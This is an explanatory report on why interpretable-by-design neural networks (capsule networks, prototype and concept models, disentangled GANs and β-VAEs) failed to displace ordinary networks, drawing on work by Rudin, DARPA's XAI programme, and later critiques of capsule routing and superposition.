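# Why interpretable-by-design neural architectures mostly lost to unconstrained ones

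## What "interpretable by design" means and how to tell whether it lost

A neural network is interpretable by design when its builders give specified internal parts a meaning that people can understand and make the output depend on those parts. Engineers usually train a network to perform well without constraining what its internal parts mean. Between about 2011 and 2020, researchers proposed several interpretable designs for images, including capsule networks, prototype networks and concept bottleneck models, and a few groups have since tried similar designs for language models. None of these displaced unconstrained networks.

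### Inside a neural network

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers of units called neurons. A picture enters as a list of numbers that record the brightness of its pixels. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and offset b outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). This output is called the neuron's activation. Each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a 93% probability that the picture shows a cat.

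Together, the activations of one layer are the network's internal representation of the picture at that depth. We can think of them as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image networks of the 2010s, use filters, which are small grids of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. The network slides each filter over the image and records how well each patch matches it, producing a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) gives the usual rough account, in which neurons in the first layer respond to simple shapes, those in later layers to more complex structures, and those near the end to abstract concepts.

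A neural network's weights start out random. During training, the computer runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error of its answers and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. That error depends only on the output. Suppose one network stores "has fur" in one neuron and "has wheels" in another. A second network might store their sum in one neuron and their difference in the other, and its next layer could recover "has fur" by adding the two numbers and halving the result. Both networks give the same answers, so training for accuracy does not favour the readable one.

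Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this point more generally in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If you multiply a representation by any invertible matrix M and apply M⁻¹ before the next weights, the model's output stays the same even though the numbers in the representation change. A function like ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately, so training has some tendency to line features up with neurons. The image network InceptionV1, for instance, has neurons that detect curves, but neurons that each match a single feature seem to be rare in large language models.

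### Superposition

One neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons as long as few of the features occur at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

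A regular pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along the two far directions. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31 as well. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if such pairs rarely occur together.

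A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues worked with tiny networks and synthetic data, and they warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The explanation has lasted nonetheless, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats mixed neurons as a possible efficient code and not necessarily a failure of training.

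If that is right, requiring each neuron to have one meaning makes the network use its neurons less efficiently. The alternative is to train the network without this requirement and then use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the features it has packed together.

### Readable parts, or explanations afterwards

*A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) traces both approaches to the 1980s, before deep learning. Statisticians of that decade devised decision trees and additive models, which a person can read directly. The researchers who revived neural networks in 1986 trained a network to recognise symmetrical rows of pixels, then examined its weights and found an algorithm they could understand. In 2012 AlexNet, a CNN, won the ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field concluded that it could make large gains by accepting opaque models.

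A bird classifier is interpretable by design if its builders force it to fill in a short list of features first, such as whether the wing is red and whether the beak is hooked, and then name the species from that list alone. They could instead train an ordinary network and, for a given photograph, calculate which pixels would most change the answer if altered. The result is a *saliency map*, a picture with the influential regions highlighted. This is post-hoc interpretation, because the tool that makes the map played no part in training.

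*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between by-design networks, which produce a prediction and its explanation together, and post-hoc methods, which need a separate explainer. Other names for by-design networks include "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design". The survey warns that adding a component meant to show each feature's contribution does not guarantee that its numbers are meaningful, because without further constraints they may encode spurious correlations.

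In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton found that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without saying which. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it can be proved to settle on a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation differs from these three properties because it can be informative without revealing how the model works.

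A model can have one of these properties without the others. A decision tree with thousands of branches is harder to simulate than a compact neural network. A linear model looks decomposable because it has one weight per input, but the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Lipton concluded that nobody can check a claim of interpretability until it specifies a definition. The networks in the coming sections offer only decomposability, usually at a single layer with ordinary opaque layers underneath. Nobody could simulate one by hand, and their training is no more transparent than any other deep network's.

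### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for building readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The paper is about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or is kept secret for commercial reasons.

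Part of the argument is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so any separate, simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% to distrust. Even if the two always gave the same answers, they might reach them for different reasons. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that the real formula seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

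Saliency maps also fail by leaving out too much. They show which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin showed two maps for the same photograph of a husky, one computed as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other as evidence for "transverse flute", and they looked essentially the same.

Rudin's more contested claim is that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. In one of her examples, which used data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had error rates similar to those of a three-rule list learned by an algorithm. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least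 one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Readable models also performed as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring competition, although its organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations.

All of these cases involve tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. The COMPAS comparison is barely relevant to neural networks, because experts designed the score by hand, and Rudin noted that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. She acknowledged that deep learning had made major gains on images, and her counterexample there was a prototype network about as accurate as the network it was built on. Lipton had also pointed out a difficulty with tables. In one medical study, linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, but only with inputs so heavily engineered that the models were no longer decomposable.

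Rudin also gave a general reason to expect accurate readable models to exist. With a finite dataset, many different models usually score within a small margin of the best one, and she called this collection the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains something simple. The argument is plausible, but for neural networks it doesn't establish how large the set is when the inputs are raw pixels or text, or whether a person could read its simple members. It also supports only the existence of a good readable model. Finding one is a constrained optimisation problem, and Rudin agreed that those are generally harder than unconstrained ones.

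She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well interpretable methods perform. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* has since called for neural networks in particular to be intrinsically interpretable, citing systematic disagreement between post-hoc tools applied to the same cases.

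### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded both approaches. Gunning and Aha describe the four-year effort in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. It began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified deep networks to learn more explainable features. Others worked on models with a readable structure, such as probabilistic logic. Still others treated a finished model as a black box and inferred a simpler approximation from its behaviour.

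The programme assumed the trade-off between performance and explainability that Rudin denied. Its best-known chart puts deep learning at the top for performance and at the bottom for explainability. Gunning and Aha label the chart "notional", and Rudin objected that it was not based on data and that its axes had no units. The evaluation plan required teams to compare each model's accuracy with that of state-of-the-art systems that gave no explanations, and to test users with full explanations, partial ones and none.

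*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides presented in 2021 by Turek, the programme's manager, reports studies with some 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. A Berkeley technique that added explanation software to a conventional CNN raised its accuracy on a bird dataset from 82.3% to 85.0% by checking whether the network was relying on the right evidence.

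These findings are mostly about people and do not show whether readable architectures are better than post-hoc tools. A user may well prefer an explanation that misdescribes the computation.

### What counts as losing

In this report, a design "lost" if it failed to become standard practice. It may still have worked as described, and it may survive in a niche, as additive models do for tabular data. Three tests distinguish the possible outcomes.

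The first is performance against a fair baseline, meaning an ordinary network of equal size trained on the same data with the same amount of compute. Unfair comparisons can favor either side. Rudin objected to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blaming interpretability for the difference. Comparing a new interpretable network only with an old or undersized CNN can instead make the interpretable design look better than it is.

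Researchers can also test whether a network's explanations are correct. They can intervene, changing an internal variable by hand to see whether the output changes as the variable's label implies. They can look for leakage, where a variable labelled "red wing" also carries information about something else, such as the background. They can also look for a side channel, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the readable parts. A network may match its baseline in accuracy and still fail all these checks, which would make it an ordinary network with misleading labels.

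The last test is whether anyone other than its proposers uses the design. Citations are weak evidence of this, since researchers often cite a design as background or as something to beat. Use in a product, or by an independent group on its own problem, is stronger evidence. Low adoption does not by itself show a technical flaw. Rudin complained that universities were training researchers in deep learning and not in interpretable methods, and that the standard software toolkits offered little support for interpretable methods. These conditions would hold back even a design that worked.

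## Capsule networks, which were meant to parse an image into parts and wholes

A capsule network groups its neurons into capsules. Each capsule stands for one thing that may appear in an image, such as a nose or a face, and its neurons together record that thing's position, size, orientation and other properties. Capsules for parts send their output to capsules for wholes. If the design works, the active capsules and the strong connections between them form a tree, with the face above the nose and mouth, much as a parse tree divides a sentence into phrases and words. A person could then read off which objects the network had found and which parts it had assigned to each.

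### The original aim was new viewpoints

The idea comes from the University of Toronto, where Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang argued in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011) that CNNs were "misguided in what they are trying to achieve". CNNs of the time relied on pooling, which keeps the strongest response from a group of neighbouring positions and discards where it occurred. Pooling makes a network tolerant of small shifts, but after several rounds the network has only a vague record of where features such as the nose and mouth are. Recognising a particular person's face depends on knowing those positions precisely.

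A capsule was supposed to output the probability that its feature is present and the feature's *pose*, meaning its position, orientation and scale. When the feature moves, the probability should stay the same and the pose should change to match.

Explicit poses let a network test whether parts form a whole. Suppose a matrix T_A describes the pose of a mouth in the image, and T_AC describes the fixed relation between a mouth and a face. Their product, T_A T_AC, predicts the face's pose. A nose with pose T_B gives a second prediction, T_B T_BC. If the two predictions match, the mouth and nose are in the right arrangement to belong to one face. When the camera moves, T_A and T_B change but T_AC and T_BC do not, so a network that has learned faces from one angle should recognise them from others.

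The 2011 network handled only the first step, from pixels to poses. Hinton and his co-authors trained it on pairs of images, one a shifted copy of the other, and also gave it the size of the shift. Each capsule computed an x and a y coordinate, added the known shift, and used the result to draw its contribution to the shifted copy. The network could draw the copy correctly only if x and y tracked the position of something, and they did in a test with 30 capsules on handwritten digits. The paper acknowledged one serious weakness. A capsule can hold only one pose, so it cannot represent two copies of its feature in the same region.

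Neither this paper nor its 2017 successor argued for capsules on the ground that people could interpret them, but others did. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, presents parsing images the way humans do as one route to more transparent networks. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) lists debuggable and interpretable models among the expected benefits. But the survey also points out that nothing in the design forces the learned pose matrices to take a geometric form that a person could interpret.

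### Routing by agreement

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) built a complete system, usually called CapsNet, that learned from labelled images how parts relate to wholes. Two ordinary convolutional layers turn an image of a digit into 1,152 "primary" capsules, each a vector of eight numbers. These feed ten digit capsules, one per class, each a vector of 16 numbers. The new component was *routing by agreement*, a procedure that sets, separately for every image, how much each primary capsule contributes to each digit capsule.

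The length of a capsule's vector represents the probability that its entity is present, and the direction represents the entity's properties. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the network passes each upper capsule's total input s through a "squashing" function:

v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) · (s / |s|)

This shortens the vector without changing its direction. A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, and a length of 3 becomes 0.9.

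For each upper capsule j, the network multiplies the output uᵢ of lower capsule i by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ. The result is a *prediction vector*, ûⱼ|ᵢ, which estimates capsule j's output from part i alone. It corresponds to T_A T_AC above.

A *coupling coefficient* cᵢⱼ is the share of lower capsule i's output that goes to upper capsule j. The network computes these shares from running scores bᵢⱼ with the softmax function, cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), which makes every share positive and each lower capsule's shares add up to 1. All scores start at zero, so at first every upper capsule gets an equal share.

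In each iteration, the network adds up the weighted predictions for each upper capsule, sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûⱼ|ᵢ, and squashes the total to get vⱼ. It then takes the scalar product of vⱼ with each prediction and adds it to the score bᵢⱼ. The product is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The updated scores determine the shares cᵢⱼ for the next iteration. Sabour and her colleagues recommended three iterations.

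For example, two lower capsules might represent a mouth and a nose, and two upper ones a face and a house. The mouth and nose capsules both predict the vector (2, 0) for the face. For the house, the mouth capsule predicts (2, 0) and the nose capsule predicts (0, 2), which are at right angles.

In the first iteration all four coupling coefficients are 0.5. The face's total input is 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 0), and squashing cuts its length from 2 to 4/5 = 0.80. The house's total input is (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, so its squashed length is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and its output is about (0.47, 0.47). The scalar product of each prediction with the corresponding output is 2 × 0.80 = 1.60 for the face and 2 × 0.47 ≈ 0.94 for the house.

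In the second iteration, the softmax turns scores of 1.60 and 0.94 into shares of about 0.66 for the face and 0.34 for the house. The face's total grows to about (2.63, 0) and its output length to 0.87. The house's total shrinks to about (0.68, 0.68) and its output length to 0.48. A third iteration would raise the face's share to about 0.85. The two parts' predictions for the face agree, so the network links the parts to it more strongly with each iteration. If trained networks behaved like this, the coupling coefficients would be the branches of the parse tree.

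### The results of 2017

Sabour and colleagues tested CapsNet mainly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on two harder variants. MultiMNIST overlays pairs of digits so that their bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average. The affNIST set distorts digits with small random rotations, stretches and shears, which were absent from the training data except as they occur naturally in handwriting.

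| Test | CapsNet | Ordinary CNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| MultiMNIST, error | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| affNIST, accuracy | 79% | 66% |

On MNIST, CapsNet had 8.2 million parameters (adjustable weights) and the CNN had 35.4 million. CapsNet made about 25 mistakes on the 10,000 test images and the CNN about 39. That difference is tiny in absolute terms, and routing accounted for little of it. During training, a decoder also had to redraw each digit from its capsule's 16 numbers. With the decoder, going from one routing iteration to three reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25%. Without it, three iterations did no better than one (0.35% against 0.34%). Routing mattered more on overlapping digits, where the same change cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%.

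Sabour and colleagues also used the decoder to see what each of a capsule's 16 numbers represented, changing one number at a time and looking at the redrawn digit. One number almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled stroke thickness, slant, or a local detail such as the length of the tail of a 2.

The weak result was on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Seven CapsNets combined had an error of 10.6%, about the same as CNNs when they were first tried on that dataset. "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" explains that capsules do best when they can account for everything in an image, and photographic backgrounds vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model. The paper compares capsule research to work on recurrent networks for speech at the start of the century, which was promising for fundamental reasons but needed many more small insights.

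### Better baselines, and routing switched off

CapsNet's 13-point lead on affNIST, the main evidence for the original promise, disappeared against a better baseline. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, noticed that the 2017 CNN lacked global average pooling, a common component that averages each filter's responses over the whole image. They added global average pooling and a single output layer to CapsNet's two convolutional layers and, like Sabour's team, stopped training when accuracy on ordinary digits reached about 99.2%. This CNN scored 94.1% on affNIST with 5.3 million parameters, while the CapsNet in their comparison scored 79% with 13.5 million.

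Removing the routing from CapsNet raised its affNIST accuracy to 81.8%. Also sharing one set of transformation matrices across all positions raised it to 93.2%, and Gu and colleagues traced this gain to the averaging over positions that results from sharing. This is awkward for the 2011 argument, because averaging over the whole image discards even more location information than the pooling Hinton had objected to, yet it gave the best generalisation to distorted digits.

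On overlapping digits, the CNN with global average pooling fell well behind CapsNet because it discarded location, and routing did help. For this task Gu and colleagues used a different CNN, with fully connected layers and filters as large as CapsNet's, which scored 97.1% to CapsNet's 95.2%. They acknowledged that no single CNN beat CapsNet on every task, and claimed only that for each advantage reported in 2017, a simple CNN could do better.

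They also tested the readable dimensions by reversing the 2017 experiment. They rotated or shifted the digit and measured how far the resulting change was concentrated in a few of the capsule's 16 numbers. The squashing function and the redrawing task both made the change more concentrated, and an ordinary CNN could use both. Routing made it less concentrated. For rotation, the score was 0.0325 without routing and 0.0031 with it. By the formula they used, a capsule in which only one number changed would score ln 16 ≈ 2.77, so in all of these networks a rotation affects many numbers at once. This is compatible with the 2017 pictures, because changing one number may visibly widen a digit even though widening the digit changes all the numbers.

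Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, had already tested routing by itself. They attached a capsule layer to ResNet-34, a standard CNN, and tried five published routing methods. As controls, they made all the link strengths equal or drew them at random between 0.8 and 1.2. On CIFAR-10, the original routing method reached 88.4% accuracy after three iterations and 86.5% after ten, while equal links reached 90.9%. Only one of the five methods beat both controls, by 0.15 percentage points, which was well within the variation between runs. Equal links also did better on digits rotated further than any in training.

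Paik and colleagues then trained networks with routing and turned it off for testing. Accuracy barely changed and sometimes improved. In another check, the upper capsule that was strongest before any routing almost always ended up with the largest share of the links, so routing mostly exaggerated a difference that already existed.

### Looking for the parse tree

A capsule network can have useless routing and still contain a readable parse tree. Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for one in 121 architectures with up to eight routing layers, training 81 on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10. A parse tree requires that the active capsules represent things present in the image, regardless of viewpoint, and that the connections between capsules change with the image's content. They concluded that neither requirement was met.

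Their main example had five layers of capsules, with 16 in each layer except the last, which had ten. To test the connections, they estimated how many different upper capsules each lower capsule in effect chose among as the image varied. In the two middle stages of routing, the estimates were about 1.7 and 1.8, although six or seven upper capsules were available. An active capsule's route was mostly fixed, so the network connected its capsules in nearly the same way for every image instead of parsing each one into its own parts and wholes. Routing varied more just below the output, where training acts directly on the capsules.

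The capsules did not work as intended either. All 16 capsules in the lowest layer were active for every image, so they could not have represented parts that some digits have and others lack. The length of a capsule's vector is supposed to record only whether a thing is present, but the lengths changed when the researchers rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted an image, and they changed more as the distortion grew.

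Many capsules were also dead, meaning their output stayed near zero for every image. In the main example, 9 of the 16 capsules in the third layer and 10 of the 16 in the fourth were dead. In one deeper network, a single layer had 29 dead capsules out of 32.

Dead capsules stay dead because training corrects a capsule's outgoing weights in proportion to its activation, and corrects the capsule in proportion to those weights. When both are close to zero, neither can grow. The output capsules do not have this problem because the training error acts on them directly. Adding routing layers therefore lowered accuracy, even though a rich parse tree needs several levels. On CIFAR-10, the best network with two routing layers reached 79% accuracy, compared with 69% for four layers and 43% for six. Paik and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra depth.

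In Mitterreiter and colleagues' results, equal links were more accurate than routing for digits (92% against 88% for the best design) but never for CIFAR-10, where they failed almost completely in some deeper networks. The paper's claim that equal links were more accurate on both datasets is therefore incorrect. Routing may help in such networks, perhaps by making them easier to train, but that would not mean it parses images into parts and wholes.

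They studied the original routing method and expected related methods that also use a softmax to have the same defect. They could not test every kind of capsule network because capsules have no formal definition. As of January 2023, the best capsule result they could find on ImageNet was 60.07% accuracy, from a 2019 variant with a different routing method. The best CNN reached about 90% and the best transformer about 91%. The 30-point gap shows that capsules were far from competitive, but it overstates how much accuracy the design loses, because the record-holders were not matched to the capsule network in size or training compute.

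### Whether the hardware was to blame

Capsule networks were also poorly suited to the available hardware. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, describe encountering this problem in their own work on capsule networks. Almost all machine-learning research runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many calculations in parallel. These chips are fast because engineers have hand-tuned a small number of routines for them, above all large matrix multiplications and standard convolutions. A convolution over capsules fits neither. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks*, explain that it amounts to many small matrix multiplications, whereas an ordinary convolution amounts to one large one.

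A researcher could have a compiler generate a new routine, but the compilers of 2019 handled only small fragments of code, and their output often ran far below the chip's top speed. The most practical option was to assemble capsules from ready-made routines, but this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the parameters of their CNN, yet it ran much more slowly and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique (2018) even designed a special chip for capsules, described in *CapsAcc*.

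The survey treats this as a case of the "hardware lottery", in which ideas succeed because they suit existing machines, and argues that nobody can properly test capsules at scale until the tools improve. This is partly right, since slow experiments discourage researchers, and faster ones might have turned up a version of routing that works.

Hardware limits explain why so few people tried large capsule networks, but they explain much less of why the small ones had no parse tree. The most damaging results come from small networks that ran without difficulty. CapsNet lost to a plain CNN on digits, where speed was no obstacle, and the dead capsules result from the equations of training, so a faster chip would not prevent them. Part of the computing load also comes from the design. CapsNet has a separate matrix for every pair of lower and upper capsules, which on MNIST makes 1,152 × 10 matrices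 of 8 × 16 numbers, or about 1.5 million parameters. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that the same design applied to full-size ImageNet pictures would need 44 billion parameters in that one layer.

The history of self-attention, a close relative of capsule routing, supports the same conclusion. Self-attention is the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, and it was not designed to build a parse tree. Like routing, it compares vectors by scalar product and turns the results into shares with a softmax, but it uses the same matrices for all its vectors and so needs far less computation. Mitterreiter and colleagues also point out that in routing, each *lower* capsule divides its output among the upper ones, so an upper capsule may receive almost nothing. In attention, the shares add up to 1 for each *receiving* vector, so none is left with almost no input.

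### Later versions and uses

Hinton's group had revised the 2017 design almost at once. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018), each capsule has a 4 × 4 matrix for its pose and a separate number for the probability that its entity is present. The network routes parts by clustering their predictions. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the predictions for each upper capsule, reassigns the parts to the distributions that fit them best, and repeats. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM.

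The version in "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" came closest to the original promise of capsule networks. The paper reports an error of 1.8% on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles, with 310,000 parameters, against 5.2% for a CNN with 4.2 million. Both networks were then trained on a limited range of camera directions until they did equally well on familiar views. On unfamiliar directions, the CNN's error was 20% and the capsule network's was 13.5%. However, the CNN lacked global average pooling, so Gu and colleagues' objection may apply here too.

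Routing seemed essential in the matrix capsule network, since the error was still 9.7% after a single iteration. Paik and colleagues found no such benefit from EM routing on the same dataset. The two results may be compatible, because Paik's team placed one capsule layer on top of a powerful CNN, which may have left little for routing to improve. Gritzman (2019) complained in *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"* that the matrix capsules paper came without source code, which made follow-up work harder.

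EM capsules also appeared to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. A similar advantage in the 2017 type of CapsNet also proved fragile. The survey describes a standard attack on CIFAR-10 that reduced a CNN's accuracy to zero and CapsNet's to 17.3%. An attack aimed at CapsNet's prediction vectors reduced its accuracy to 4.8%.

*Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, by Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, dropped both the training labels and the iterative routing. The network reconstructs an image by arranging learned templates for parts, and models the arrangement with a few object capsules that predict the parts' poses. The object capsules separated the classes with 98.7% accuracy on MNIST but only 55% on photographs of house numbers.

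In December 2020 Hinton wrote on Twitter that finding an object's natural parts without supervision was "a crucial step" towards parsing images, and that it could be done by starting from point clouds, which record a shape as a set of positions in three dimensions. Synced (2020) reported the remark alongside a new paper of his on capsules for such data. His emphasis on finding parts fits what Mitterreiter and colleagues later saw in CapsNet's lowest layer, where no capsule corresponded to a part that could be present or absent.

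In 2021 Hinton proposed GLOM, which abandons routing. Every patch of the image keeps one vector for each level of the hierarchy, and patches that belong to the same object should settle on the same vector at the object's level. Islands of matching vectors would replace capsules as the nodes of the parse tree. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, nobody had implemented GLOM by January 2023.

Capsules found a niche of users outside Hinton's circle. The 2022 survey found that the number of capsule papers per year had levelled off, though it was still rising at leading conferences, and that most applications used the 2017 design in fields where labelled data is scarce. One group put capsules into U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in medical scans, and cut its parameters by 95.4% while setting a record on lung images. In diagnosing faults in machine bearings, a capsule network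 averaged 97.2% over six tasks, against 94.6% for the best rival. Others applied capsules to satellite-style images with many colour bands and to detecting forged video. Some of the margins are small, and a stronger baseline might erase them, as one did on affNIST.

Few of these groups chose capsules to make their models easier to interpret. One exception was a group that built a system to infer a user's intention from a typed request. The group inspected the routing coefficients and found that they linked particular words to particular intentions.

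## Disentangled GANs, which were meant to give each control one meaning

Changing one of the 16 numbers in a digit capsule sometimes changed one recognisable property of the redrawn digit, such as its width. Researchers working on image generation wanted every control to work this way, with one number for width, another for slant, and neither affecting the other. They call this *disentanglement*, and they call the properties that differ between images *factors of variation*. A person could interpret such a generator by changing one control at a time and watching the picture. The best-known attempt, InfoGAN, modified the generative adversarial network (GAN), one of the two leading types of image generator in 2016.

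### How a GAN works

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G receives a list of random numbers z, called noise, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator. The two networks train against each other on the quantity

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E means an average over many examples. Training adjusts D to raise V, which requires probabilities near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. It adjusts G to lower V.

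For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data(x) and p_G(x) are the frequencies of the image x among real and generated images. If the generator produces every image as often as it occurs in the data, this ratio is always 1/2, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

The GAN objective V doesn't constrain how the generator uses its noise, so one number in the noise may affect a digit's identity, slant and thickness at once. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) reports that varying a single input of an ordinary GAN changed the digits in ways that had no clear meaning.

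### What InfoGAN added

Chen's team split the generator's input into noise z and a short code c, which was supposed to carry the meaningful factors. For handwritten digits, the code had one variable with ten possible values and two continuous variables between −1 and 1, alongside 62 noise numbers. The split does nothing by itself, because a generator can match the data perfectly while ignoring c. InfoGAN therefore also rewards the generator for high *mutual information* between the code and the image:

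I(c; G(z, c)) = H(c) − H(c | G(z, c))

Here H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the image, and H(c | G(z, c)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference ranges from zero, when the code has no effect on the image, to H(c), when the image completely determines the code.

Calculating this exactly requires the true probability of each code given an image, which is hard to obtain. InfoGAN uses an estimate from a third network, Q, which receives a generated image and outputs a probability for each possible code. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

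L = E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; G(z, c))

The gap between the two sides is the average distance between Q's probabilities and the true ones, and it is zero when Q is exactly right. InfoGAN trains G and Q to minimise V − λL, while D still maximises V. The constant λ sets the weight of the code relative to realism.

With ten equally likely values, H(c) is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If the image contains no trace of the code, Q can do no better than give each value a probability of 0.1, whose logarithm is −2.30, so the bound is zero. If Q identifies every code with certainty, the logarithm is zero and the bound is 2.30. In the digit experiment, the bound quickly reached 2.30. Q added almost no computation because it shared nearly all its layers with the discriminator.

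### What the codes captured

On images of digits, the ten-valued variable mostly selected which digit appeared. Chen and colleagues matched each value to a digit and used the variable as a classifier with a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels. One continuous variable controlled rotation and the other controlled width. Both still worked when the researchers varied them from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training.

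On computer-generated faces, different codes captured the head's side-to-side direction, its elevation, the lighting, and the width of the face. An earlier method had needed supervision to learn the first three. On chairs, the codes captured rotation and width. On about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, they captured head direction, glasses, hairstyle and expression, even though no person in the dataset appeared in more than one pose.

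The evidence for these codes was almost entirely pictures, some of which the researchers had selected. For each factor of the faces and chairs, they showed the one training run out of five that most resembled the earlier supervised results. They also used different settings for different factors, such as a λ of 10 for the continuous code that captured chair rotation and 0.05 for the one that captured chair width. Training used no labels, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and this influenced which networks readers saw.

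### The β-VAE and the first scores

The other leading image generator of the time was the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image x into a few numbers z, and its decoder redraws the image from them. For each number, the encoder outputs a bell curve with a mean and a spread instead of an exact value. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one constant, β, to the quantity that training maximises:

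E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second, the KL divergence, penalises the encoder's output q(z | x) for departing from p(z), a standard bell curve in which all the numbers are independent. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β limits how much z can record about the image and pushes its numbers towards independence. This often makes the redrawn picture blurrier, because z can no longer hold as much fine detail.

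Higgins's team also proposed a score so that researchers could compare methods without relying on selected pictures. They generated pairs of images that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. They then measured how much each internal number differed within the pairs, and trained a simple classifier to identify the shared factor from these differences. This is easy with a disentangled network, because the number for size barely differs between two images of the same size.

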